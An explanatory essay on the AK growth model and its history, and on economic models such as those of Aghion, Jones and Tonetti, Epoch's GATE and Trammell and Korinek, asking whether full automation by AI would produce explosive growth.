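# The AK growth model and the argument that full automation brings explosive growth

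## How the AK model works and where it came from

In the AK model of economic growth, a country's output is proportional to its stock of capital, meaning its machines, buildings and computers. The model is named after its formula, Y = AK, where Y is a year's output, K is the capital stock, and A is the output that one unit of capital yields in a year. Economists took up the model in the 1980s and 1990s to explain how growth can go on indefinitely without new technology arriving from outside the economy. It described past growth rather poorly. Several economists have since used it, or extensions of it, to ask whether full automation would make growth far faster than it is today. The model suits this question because its formula has no workers in it. If AI systems and robots could do every job, production would need only things that production itself can make, and the AK model is the simplest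 way to represent such an economy.

Growth depends heavily on whether inputs are *accumulable*, meaning that investing output increases their stock. Lathes are accumulable because a factory can make lathes for other factories. Human labour in rich countries today isn't, because investing more output doesn't cause more workers to be born.

### Why growth from investment runs out

Robert Solow's 1956 paper *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* describes an economy that makes a single good from capital and labour, consumes part of it and adds the rest to the capital stock. Production has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output. The labour force, L, grows at a rate set by population growth, regardless of how much people invest. Solow notes this asymmetry between capital and labour in a footnote: "Here capital cannot be used to produce labor."

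Economists often model such an economy with the Cobb-Douglas production function, Y = K^α L^(1−α). The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and under competition it equals capital's share of income. A typical value is one third. With that value, and with labour held constant at L = 1, the function becomes Y = K^(1/3). Doubling the capital stock then raises output by about 26%, because the cube root of 2 is about 1.26.

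Now suppose that people invest a quarter of output (s = 0.25) and that a twentieth of the capital wears out each year (δ = 0.05). Capital grows by the difference between investment and wear, sY − δK. An economy that starts with one unit of capital passes through these stages:

| Capital | Output | Investment | Wear | Growth of capital per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 20% |
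| 2 | 1.26 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 10.7% |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 4.9% |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25% |
| 11.2 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0% |

Each time the capital stock doubles, the amount that wears out also doubles, but the output that funds replacement rises by only 26%. When the capital stock reaches about 11.2, all investment goes to replacing worn-out capital, and growth stops.

Saving more only postpones this. If people invested half of output instead of a quarter, capital would settle at about 31.6 and output would settle 41% higher than before. With a growing labour force, capital and output eventually grow at the same rate as labour, so output per person stays constant. In the Solow model, living standards keep rising only if there is technical progress, which the model takes as given.

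### The growth rate sA − δ

Replace the production function with Y = AK and keep everything else. The yearly change in capital is still investment minus wear:

change in K = sY − δK

Substituting AK for Y gives

change in K = sAK − δK

and dividing both sides by K gives the growth rate of capital:

g = sA − δ

Output is proportional to capital, so the two grow at the same rate. That rate does not depend on the amount of capital, K, so the economy grows as fast with a thousand units of capital as with one. A rise in the saving share raises the growth rate permanently, whereas in the Solow model it raises only the level of output.

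If A is one third, a machine costing $300,000 adds $100,000 a year to output and repays its cost in three years. With s and δ as before, output grows by 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or about 3.3% a year, indefinitely. It doubles about every 21 years, which is respectable growth but not explosive.

For growth of 30% a year, a threshold that some forecasters use for "explosive" growth, sA has to reach 0.35. At the same saving share, A would have to be 1.4, so the $300,000 machine would have to add $420,000 a year and repay its cost in under nine months. Saving more wouldn't be enough without such machines, because with A at one third, even a society that invested its entire output would grow at only about 28% a year.

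Constant returns to capital therefore give steady growth. Nothing in the formula makes the growth rate rise over time, and its level depends mainly on A.

### How economists arrived at constant returns

Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar derived the growth rate sA − δ in the 1930s and 1940s, before the AK model. They assumed that production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions, so output rises with capital as long as there are spare workers to hire. Marvin Frankel wanted to keep their link between saving and growth, but in an economy with full employment where firms can substitute machines for workers. According to the textbook account in *The AK Model* (Aghion and Howitt, 2008), Frankel's 1962 paper presented the first AK model that could explain lasting growth in output per person.

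In Frankel's model, each firm has an ordinary Cobb-Douglas production function, with diminishing returns to its own capital. But firms learn by installing and using new equipment, and their knowledge spills over to other firms. The productivity that all firms share is therefore proportional to K^η, where K is the total capital stock and η measures the strength of the spillover. This makes total output proportional to K^(α+η).

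What happens next depends on the sum of the two exponents. If it is below one, the spillover is too weak to offset diminishing returns and growth dies out as in the Solow model. If it is exactly one, the result is Y = AK. If it is above one, growth keeps speeding up, and this is the case that Aghion and Howitt call "explosive". (Their label refers to acceleration, whereas the 30% threshold refers to speed. An economy can have either without the other.)

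The middle case holds only when the combined exponent is exactly one, so with α at one third, η has to be exactly two thirds. Suppose, using the numbers above, that capital starts at one unit with growth of 3.3% and then rises a hundredfold. Growth climbs to 8.2% and keeps climbing if the combined exponent is 1.1, but falls to about 0.3% and has nearly stopped if it is 0.9. Frankel's paper attracted little notice at the time, and *Economies of Scale and Constant Returns to Capital* (2000), a note in the *American Economic Review*, argued that it deserved wider recognition. Paul Romer's much better-known 1986 model relies on the same kind of spillover.

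Sergio Rebelo's model in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* (1990, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1991) has no spillovers. It divides inputs into reproducible ones, which people can accumulate, and non-reproducible ones such as land. One part of the economy makes capital goods from capital goods alone, and another makes consumption goods from capital and land. Capital then grows at a constant rate forever, and consumption grows with it, though more slowly. If the exponent on capital in making consumption goods is one half, capital growth of 4% a year gives consumption growth of 2%. The amount of land affects how much people consume at any date but not how fast consumption grows.

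Rebelo then adds a second kind of capital good, which needs land, and growth still continues. Lasting growth requires only a "core" of capital goods that the economy can make without using any non-reproducible input, directly or indirectly. A robot that other robots assemble is therefore outside the core if one of those robots needs a part that only a human technician can make. If every capital good needs land or raw labour, then under constant returns to scale the growth of capital falls to zero even if people invest everything they produce.

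This version of the model doesn't require a parameter to happen to take one exact value. Constant returns to scale mean that doubling all the inputs doubles output, so if capital is the only input, doubling capital doubles output. As Rebelo notes, a function of one variable with constant returns has to be a straight line. The model does need a core of capital goods produced only from capital. In 1990 it was hard to believe that such a core existed, because workers seemed indispensable everywhere. Rebelo's answer was to count skills and education as capital too. Machines that build machines would be another way to get such a core.

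Growth can last even if firms still use labour, as long as they could produce without it. The *elasticity of substitution*, ε, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. If firms then raise their ratio of machines to workers by less than 10%, the elasticity is below one and the two inputs are gross complements. If they raise it by more than 10%, the elasticity is above one and the inputs are gross substitutes. An ordinary lorry and its driver have an elasticity close to zero, because a firm with one driver has no use for a second lorry. A lorry that can drive itself is a substitute for the driver. In the Cobb-Douglas function, the elasticity is exactly one and output without labour is zero.

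Solow had already seen in 1956 that other production functions behave differently. In one of his examples, each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before, but always enough for accumulation to continue, so output per person grows without limit. Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli later studied a function of this kind, which Rebelo describes as an ordinary production function with an AK term added. An example with the numbers used here is Y = K/3 + K^(1/3), where an extra unit of capital always adds more than a third of a unit of output. The growth rate of capital starts at 28% a year, slows to about 10% when capital reaches 8, and then falls towards a limit of 3.3%.

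### The test against the past

If the AK model describes real economies, a country that permanently raises the share of output it invests should grow faster from then on. Charles Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, tested this prediction on data from the United States and fourteen other advanced economies. American growth has been so even that a constant growth rate fitted to output per person from 1880 to 1929, and extended to 1987, would have overestimated the 1987 level by only about 5%.

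Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, investment in machinery and transport equipment rose from between 4% and 5% of output to more than 7% in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and from 3.4% to 9.8% in Japan. In the AK model with A at one third, three extra points of investment should permanently add one percentage point to growth, but growth rates held steady or fell over the period. Jones also estimated that a permanent rise in investment lifts growth for less than eight years. By then, a one-point rise in the investment share has raised output per person by a little over 1%, which is roughly what the Solow model predicts.

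These results are not conclusive. Jones's statistical range for the change in American growth includes a rise of almost two percentage points. Part of the increase in American investment also went to replacing equipment, which wears out faster than buildings, and the upward trend in investment is much weaker once this replacement is subtracted.

Other economists have disputed the finding itself. Li (2002), in *Is the AK model still alive?*, used a broader measure of investment and found that it had a positive long-run effect on growth in 24 rich countries from 1950 to 1992, and in five of them back to 1870. Bond, Leblebicioglu and Schiantarelli (2004), in *Capital Accumulation and Growth*, found the same in data on 98 countries between 1960 and 1998. They also identified a possible flaw in tests like Jones's. A bad harvest that cuts output for one year lowers growth that year and raises it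 the next, as output recovers. Such rebounds can bias the estimated effect of investment in a regression that uses last year's growth to help predict this year's. Bond and colleagues could not say in advance whether the estimate would be too high or too low, but they found a substantial long-run effect with a method that allows for the problem.

So the time-series evidence is more divided than Jones's paper suggests. The replies still don't support Y = AK, because investment can have a lasting effect on growth without output being strictly proportional to capital. The AK model also implies that two economies with the same saving share and the same A grow at the same rate for ever, so the poorer one never gains on the richer. Yet poorer American states have grown faster than richer ones since 1880. And when Mankiw, Romer and Weil estimated the exponents on physical and human capital from data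 on many countries, each was about a third. Their sum is about two thirds, well below the sum of one that the AK model requires. Aghion and Howitt conclude that the evidence favours diminishing returns, and they attribute the model's problems to its treatment of the accumulation of machines and the advance of technology as a single process.

This evidence can neither refute nor support the argument about automation, which is conditional: if capital can do all the work, and production has constant returns to scale, then output is proportional to capital. The data come from economies where capital couldn't do all the work, because machines needed people to run, repair and direct them. Investment in those economies could add machines but not enlarge the labour supply, so one would expect a boost to growth that fades within a decade.

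Besides the absence of workers, the condition requires that there be no scarce resource, such as land, that people cannot add to. Solow pointed out that constant returns in capital and labour amount to assuming this, and the assumption remains when labour is removed. If the machines need ores, sites or energy that investment cannot expand and nothing can replace, Rebelo's result about essential land applies, and growth in a fully automated economy declines much as it does in the table above.

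The historical record doesn't establish the value of A either, because capital today produces its output with human help. Most present-day machines would produce very little alone, though future ones might produce a great deal. A also doesn't have to stay constant. Jones notes in a footnote that growth in an AK economy would accelerate if A kept rising. The data show no such acceleration, and Jones gives this as the reason the standard model has to hold A constant. If automating more tasks kept raising A, the same algebra would predict accelerating growth in the future.

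## Aghion, Jones and Jones on full and nearly full automation

Charles Jones, whose tests counted against the AK model as a description of past growth, later used it with two co-authors to describe a possible future. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has run for at least 200 years. They divide production into many tasks, with capital doing a fraction b of them and labour the rest.

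In an earlier model of this kind, by Joseph Zeira, the tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas function whose exponent α is the share of tasks that capital does. If productivity rises at rate g, output per person eventually grows at g/(1 − α). With g at 1.33% a year, automating a third of the tasks gives growth of 2%, and automating two thirds gives 4%. But American firms automated a great deal in the twentieth century while growth and capital's share of income stayed roughly constant. Aghion and colleagues therefore assume an elasticity of substitution below one, which makes the tasks gross complements. The scarcest tasks, which economists call *weak links*, then limit output however plentiful the others become.

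### Growth when A keeps rising

When capital can do every task (b = 1), labour drops out and the production function becomes Y = AK. But A now rises at rate g, as new ideas improve the machines. Output is A times K, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs, and capital still grows at sA − δ. Output therefore grows at

g + sA − δ

which increases as A increases. Suppose that A starts at one third and rises by 2% a year, with s = 0.25 and δ = 0.05 as before. Growth starts at 5.3% a year, reaches about 14% after 35 years, when A has doubled, and passes 30% after about 69 years. By then output is nearly 30,000 times its starting level. If A rises by 5% a year instead, growth passes 30% after 26 years.

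Aghion and colleagues call this a *Type I* growth explosion, in which the growth rate increases without bound but is finite at every date. In a *Type II* explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. This happens, for example, if the growth rate is proportional to output itself. An economy that starts at 5% then takes 10 years to double, 5 years to double again, then 2.5, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. Real output can't be infinite, so a Type II result means that something outside the model must eventually limit growth. Automating production alone gives only Type I, but Aghion and colleagues get Type II by letting machines do research as well.

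### The ceiling set by the last tasks

Now let b be slightly below one. With an elasticity of 0.5, and with A set to one to keep the numbers round, output is

Y = 1 / [b²/K + (1 − b)²/L]

The fraction b enters squared because automation has two effects on capital: machines do more of the tasks, and a given stock of machines has to spread more thinly over them. For labour the effects run the other way, since the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. With one unit of labour and nine tenths of the tasks automated, adding capital has these results:

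| Capital | Output | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 90% |
| 18 | 18.2 | 82% |
| 90 | 52.6 | 47% |
| 900 | 91.7 | 8% |
| unlimited | 100 | 0% |

Machines do 90% of the tasks in every row, but their owners' share of income falls towards zero. As machine-made goods become abundant, their prices collapse and people spend most of their income on what still needs labour. This is a version of *Baumol's cost disease*, named after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with rapid productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while sectors with slow productivity growth expand.

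The ceiling on output is L/(1 − b)², which is 100 at b = 0.9 and 10,000 at b = 0.99. Only at b = 1 does it disappear. So in the long run there is a sharp difference between full automation and 99% automation, but it may take a while to show. An economy with an output of 10 and growth of 30% a year would need 26 years to reach 10,000. A few tasks that always need people would end explosive growth without necessarily preventing decades of it. (Whether such tasks exist is disputed, and Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy takes up the question.)

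### Steady growth with almost everything automated

The ceiling rises as b does. If firms automate 1% of the *remaining* labour tasks each year, 1 − b shrinks by 1% and the ceiling rises by about 2%. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that starts with no automation and automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, and growth settles at a constant rate. Capital's share of income starts at zero and levels off near one third, so workers still earn about two thirds of income even as the fraction of tasks they do approaches zero.

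In a footnote, they credit the economist Pascual Restrepo with the point that sufficiently fast automation turns the same model into AK. With A at one, machines alone could expand output by sA − δ, or 20% a year. By the formula above, the ceiling rises that fast only if firms automate about a tenth of the remaining tasks every year. If they automate more slowly, the labour tasks hold growth back; if they automate faster, machines become the scarcer input and capital's share tends to 100%. With A at one third, automating less than 2% of the remaining tasks a year is enough to reach AK, but the AK economy then grows at only 3.3% a year.

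The steady path also requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress, which Aghion, Jones and Jones say "seems too extreme". Tractors, for example, kept improving after they replaced horses. In another of their simulations, A rises by 2% a year and automation proceeds at the pace that keeps capital's share constant. Growth then accelerates for as long as automation continues.

### Weak links that are physical

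Among their objections to growth explosions, Aghion and colleagues suggest that human research could become unprofitable if each invention displaced the last almost at once. They also suggest that tasks that are hard to improve could limit growth even if machines did all the work. Computers became about a hundred billion times faster between the 1940s and 2016, while power plants improved modestly, and Carnot's theorem limits how much of their heat power plants can turn into work. If energy is essential to production, a superintelligent machine would still face that limit.

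Physical limits of this kind can cap the growth rate without stopping growth, because they limit A. Suppose that machines do every task but can improve at only half of them. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited improvement at those tasks lets people shift all their capital to the other half, and A rises at most fourfold. If A started at one third, it would stop at four thirds, and growth would level off at about 28% a year. With an elasticity of 0.3, the limit would be about 17%. A resource that investment can't expand, such as land, constrains growth more severely, because it makes returns to capital diminish again.

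Charles Jones has since applied the weak-links argument to AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that machines may come to do everything a person can, and that growth may accelerate as a result. He expects the acceleration to be slow, because the large gains arrive only after the vast majority of weak links have gone. Americans have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but average growth has stayed at 2% a year. (He also warns that weak links could bring the dangers forward, since an attacker needs to break only one.)

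The share of income that goes to computers is more direct evidence. Computers became far cheaper and more numerous after 2000, while their share of American business income fell from about 4.3% to 3%. If they substituted easily for everything else, their share should have risen.

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so by Jones's reasoning an unlimited free supply of it would raise output by only about 2%. Jones also calculates that output would rise by just 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, taken as half of all inputs, according to the Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay wrote that summary.

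Such calculations hold the rest of the economy fixed, so the displaced workers in effect produce nothing. With an elasticity of 0.3 and income split equally between cognitive labour, other labour and capital, unlimited cognitive output raises total output by 19%. If the displaced workers move into the remaining labour tasks and do them as well as the people already there, the rise is 48%, before any new investment. These are one-off gains, and growth depends on how quickly they follow one another.

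### What American history implies about the pace

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure that pace. In their model, firms automate a task when a machine becomes the cheaper way to do it. At that moment the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and people barely do.

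Official statistics record output, inputs and incomes, but not which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one at various dates. By this measure, capital did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with high labour costs first. Together with an elasticity of 0.3, these figures imply that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did at theirs.

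They then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines and people improved at their historical rates. Machines would have become superb at a third of the tasks, and the other two thirds would have held output back. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have vanished. (Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour don't explain.)

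This figure depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and exceeds 100% with 0.5. If firms automated at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over workers drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method can no longer show that automation mattered much. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti put the lead at five points and warned that the use of ChatGPT was the weakest part of the work.

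To project future growth, they let machines take over tasks in research as well as production, and run the model with two sets of numbers. If the future resembles the history of private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and output per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones gives a newer figure of 13% for 2040. The computer-industry version is an extreme case, since its growth rate at the starting date of 2020 is 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate.

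Growth in this model explodes if a number that works like the sum of exponents in Frankel's model is above one, and settles at a constant rate if it is below one. Jones and Tonetti calculate the number by dividing the automation rate by 1 − ε, adding the rate at which workers improve at their tasks, and dividing the total by the growth rate of output. The private-business history gives 0.95 and the computer industry about 2. At 0.95, growth eventually climbs to 19% a year, but extremely slowly. By the same formula, an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3 would raise the private-business figure to about 1.3, well above the threshold. The forecast of 2.5% growth by 2075 therefore comes from an economy close to the threshold, and fairly small errors in the inputs could change the result to explosive growth.

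### A model that starts from computing power

The research organisation Epoch AI gets much faster growth from its model GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous). In *GATE* (2025), investment buys chips and research, which together raise the computing power available for AI. More computing power lets AI do a larger fraction of labour tasks, and do each more cheaply. The extra output pays for further investment. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest so as to maximise the present value of everyone's consumption.

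In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that, with the default settings, growth of world output can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. Growth was still 12% a year at 40% automation in a more cautious version, in which displaced workers can't change tasks, investors doubt how far automation will go, and AI developers capture only part of the value of their research.

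These percentages aren't comparable with those of Jones and Tonetti. GATE's are shares of the tasks people do now, whereas Jones and Tonetti's also include everything machines had already taken over, both before and since 1950. Automating 30% of today's labour tasks would raise Jones and Tonetti's measure from 81% to about 87%, which would take 21 years at the historical rate of 1.7% a year.

### Where the gap comes from

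A rough calculation separates the effect of the elasticity from that of speed. Suppose that AI supplies unlimited output in 30% of today's labour tasks, displaced workers move to the other 70%, and the rest of the capital stock keeps pace. GATE's default elasticity is about 0.61, and output can then rise at most 2.5-fold. With an elasticity of 0.3 it can rise at most 1.7-fold. Spread over different periods, these gains imply the following yearly growth:

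| Elasticity between tasks | Within 5 years | Within 21 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 20% | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 2.5% |

Changing the elasticity roughly halves or doubles growth, while changing the speed alters it more than fourfold. This fits Potlogea and Ho's finding that much tighter bottlenecks usually do not prevent large accelerations in GATE.

The evidence on the elasticity favours Jones and Tonetti. Havranek, Gechert and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 once they corrected for publication bias and two methodological problems. Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 from Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, and 0.4 to 0.5 from Alwyn Young. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based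 Technical Change*, also finds that the productivities of capital and labour trade off against each other, as expected if automation spreads capital over more tasks and concentrates labour on fewer.

All these estimates measure substitution between capital and labour, not between tasks. When wages rise, firms substitute between tasks and also automate some of them, and the estimates may reflect both responses. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat them as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks. On that basis, GATE's 0.61 is high but within the range. The estimates also come from a period when machines could do far fewer tasks than AI may do, so they provide little evidence of how readily firms could replace people in the tasks that remain.

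The evidence on speed is weaker on both sides. Jones and Tonetti's record is long, but ChatGPT compiled its automation figures, and their data on the computer and software industries end in 2017. Automation in private business has slowed slightly since 2000, while in software it has accelerated to more than 4% of the remaining tasks a year. GATE's speed depends on enormous investment. Its planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24% of world output and fifty times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate project. Adding investor doubts and the research problem lowers that share only to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, but they concede that the model may be missing something that investors see. They also call its default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Since investment drives automation in GATE, its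 mismatch with actual spending is a good reason to doubt its predicted dates.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) raises the opposite doubt about extrapolating from history. Coey points out that Jones and Tonetti's model has one general stock of ideas, which improves machines at all tasks in fixed proportions. But improvements to weak links pay best, so companies have strong reasons to aim research at them. This is a serious objection to projecting a constant pattern of automation, although strong incentives haven't made every bottleneck easy to remove. Coey also suggests modelling AI systems as digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment.

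Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The blogger expects general-purpose robots by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. At b = 1 the task model does become AK whatever the elasticity, but the elasticity still determines how far slow-improving machines hold back A, as in the example where growth levels off at 28% or 17%. The robot forecast is much less certain than the algebra. It assumes that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones, and that the remaining problems are mostly ordinary hardware engineering.

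## Trammell and Korinek on self-replicating machines and automated research

In the models of Aghion and colleagues, machines take over tasks one after another. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start from machines that can already replace a worker in any job. They work out the effects on growth and wages, then add research that needs no people. They revised the survey in September 2025 and later published it in the *Annual Review of Economics*.

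### Machines that replace workers one for one

If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, their outputs simply add up:

Y = AK + BL

Here B is the output of one worker. Since output can take the form of more machines, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is one third, a machine takes three years to build another.

Suppose machines at first produce a third of output and workers two thirds, and that A, s and δ have the same values as before. Growth starts at 6.7% a year, because people also invest part of what the workers produce, and then falls towards the AK rate of 3.3%. Labour's share of income drops from two thirds to 7% after 50 years and to about 1% after a century, because the number of machines grows while the number of workers and their output stay the same.

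This also changes which inventions are most profitable. Today workers are the scarce input, so the most profitable inventions tend to make workers more productive. Once labour's share has fallen to 7%, a 1% rise in B adds 0.07% to output, while a 1% rise in A adds 0.93%. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect inventors to concentrate on raising A, and a rising A produces accelerating growth of Type I.

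Machines might be able to build machines without human labour, as in Rebelo's core of capital goods, while consumption goods still needed both capital and labour. Labour's share of the consumption sector would then stay constant as capital grew only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour were exactly one. In that case, with α at one third, consumption would grow a third as fast as capital. If the elasticity were below one, labour would limit consumption growth, and if it were above one, labour's share would fall to zero.

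Wages are much harder to predict than labour's share. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, wages equal B and rise only if workers become more productive. If machines are close but imperfect substitutes, wages rise quickly, because abundant machines make each worker slightly more useful. But wages can fall, since better robots attract investment that would otherwise have equipped workers. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, with α at one third, wages fall unless workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as robots' productivity. Scarce land makes falling wages more likely, because robots compete with people for it.

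### When costly robots become profitable

Trammell and Korinek argue that rising wages would eventually make automation worthwhile even if capable machines stayed expensive. Forecasts of full automation usually assume that such machines will soon become cheap. A robot is worth buying when the yearly wages it saves, divided by its price, exceed the return on ordinary equipment. In a growing economy, wages rise while the return on equipment stays roughly constant, so even an expensive robot eventually meets this condition.

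With α at one third, firms reach that point when equipment per worker is worth half the price of a robot that can replace the worker. Suppose equipment is worth $200,000 per worker and the robot costs $1 million. No firm buys the robot today, but if equipment per worker grows by 2% a year, it passes $500,000 after about 46 years. From then on, firms invest in robots as well as equipment, and capital can expand the workforce.

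Trammell and Korinek think new kinds of work would only delay this. People have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, so machines that matched all of them could also do jobs that don't exist yet.

The argument holds only if such robots can be built at some price and that price doesn't rise along with wages. If building and repairing robots took a lot of human work, higher wages would make robots more expensive too. The argument also doesn't establish a date, because the timing depends on the price. On the same assumptions, a robot that cost $10 million would not become profitable for 163 years.

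### Whether people would keep investing

Acceleration also needs continued investment, and a rising interest rate could lead people to save less, because they could reach a given income with smaller savings. Automation might also shift income towards people who spend most of it, such as retired owners of capital. In the standard model of saving, people choose a path on which

growth of consumption = (interest rate − impatience) / curvature

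Impatience is the rate at which people discount the future, and curvature measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If curvature is 2, doubling a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth a quarter as much to them. With impatience at 2%, an interest rate of 12% gives consumption growth of 5% a year, and an interest rate of 42% gives 20%. The interest rate rises with A, so if A keeps rising, consumption growth rises without limit. People then have to invest enough to produce the goods they consume.

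The exception is satiation. To hold growth at 5% while the interest rate rose from 12% to 42%, curvature would have to rise from 2 to 8, where doubling consumption would make an extra dollar worth 1/256 as much. Curvature would also have to keep rising for as long as A did. People might lose interest in more of the same goods that quickly, but they also invent new ones. Trammell (2025) cautions in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that economic theory alone gives little basis for predicting how fast GDP would then grow.

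### Land and other fixed resources

A common objection is that natural resources will stop the growth that automation starts. To test it, Trammell and Korinek add a fixed factor, which they call land, in Cobb-Douglas form. If land receives 5% of income and machines do all the work, output is proportional to A × K^0.95. In the long run capital and output grow at the same rate, g, so

g = growth of A + 0.95g

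and g is the growth of A divided by 0.05. Productivity growth of 1% a year therefore gives output growth of 20%. The same formula gives 1.5% when capital's share is one third, because the other inputs then hold capital back much more. With land, growth becomes high but stops accelerating.

Growth could take a very long time to reach 20%. If a unit of capital yields a third of a unit of output at first, growth starts at about 4%, reaches 8% after some 55 years and passes 17% after about 210. If it yields two units at first, growth starts at about 44% and declines towards 20%. Growth in the first decades therefore depends more on how productive the first fully automated economy is than on the drag from land.

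The 5% figure is an upper estimate of what natural resources earn today. Trammell and Korinek add that people use energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, and that rare-earth metals are widespread in low concentrations, so enough energy would make them available. But the Cobb-Douglas form guarantees that land's share stays at 5% however scarce land becomes. If resources and machines are gross complements, the share rises towards 100%. Starting from 5%, and with no improvement in how efficiently people use resources, output can rise only this far:

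| Elasticity between resources and machines | Largest possible rise in output |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold |
| 0.8 | 160,000-fold |

At 30% growth a year, a 20-fold rise takes about 11 years. After that, output can grow only as fast as people learn to do more with the same resources. In studies that Trammell and Korinek cite, the estimated elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is often far below one over short periods but considerably higher over long ones. Very rapid growth would leave little time for the slower kinds of substitution, so resources might limit explosive growth more than long-run estimates suggest.

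### The loop through research

So far A has grown at a rate that the model takes as given. In the standard account of research, which economists call semi-endogenous growth, that rate depends on research effort and on how much people have already discovered:

growth of A is proportional to (research effort)^λ / A^β

If λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress. If β is above zero, ideas become harder to find as technology advances. In the long run, technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues have estimated λ/β at about one third.

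If machines do the research, effort grows with the capital stock, and this creates a loop. Better technology raises output, higher output pays for more capital, and more capital speeds up research. More capital also raises output directly, so when A doubles, capital eventually rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1−α)). Suppose that λ is 1 and β is 3, which gives the ratio of one third. Each doubling of A then has these effects:

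| α in production | Research effort | Difficulty of new ideas | Growth rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | × 2.8 | × 8 | falls by about two thirds |
| 2/3 | × 8 | × 8 | stays constant |
| 0.8 | × 32 | × 8 | × 4 |

The loop produces a Type II explosion when λ/β exceeds 1 − α. With λ/β at one third, α has to exceed two thirds, about twice capital's present share of income. If machines do all of production as well as research, 1 − α is zero, and any positive λ is enough. If land has a 5% share, λ/β has to exceed only 0.05. So land that would stop acceleration under constant productivity growth doesn't stop it when research is also automated.

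Aghion and colleagues gave an equivalent condition in 2019, but the last step of their proof was wrong. Trammell found the error and proved the same condition correctly. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) presents a shorter proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which describes the condition as a "loop gain" above one. A 1% improvement in technology raises capital by 1/(1 − α)%, and each 1% of extra capital raises technology by λ/β%. If the product of these two numbers is above one, each round adds more than the one before.

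Automating research alone has weaker effects. If labour still limits production, a Type II explosion requires λ/β above one. With a ratio of one third, the long-run growth rate of technology rises only from a third to half of the population's growth rate. Automating research could still give growth a large temporary boost. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The computing capacity of Nvidia chips in use has doubled about every ten months. The boost could also lead to earlier development of machines that automate production, which would make the acceleration last.

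### Three objections to automated research

The ratio λ/β might be lower than these models require, because ideas might run out. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing, and suggest that AI could solve "a problem with the fishermen" without changing what is in the pond. If the number of possible discoveries is finite, β must eventually rise without limit, so no explosion can last forever.

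Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why the ratio λ/β could be higher for AI than for people. AI developers can build larger minds as well as more of them, and larger minds might combine more ideas at once. Developers can also copy the best researcher, whereas a growing human research workforce has to draw on less able people. One study that adjusts for this decline in average ability puts λ/β at about three fifths, which would lower the required α to 40%. The ratio appears to be about five in semiconductors and above one in AI software. These figures could be too high, because some of the progress attributed to each industry may have come from ideas elsewhere. AI research may also need data from real economic activity, which virtual researchers can't produce by thinking, however many there are.

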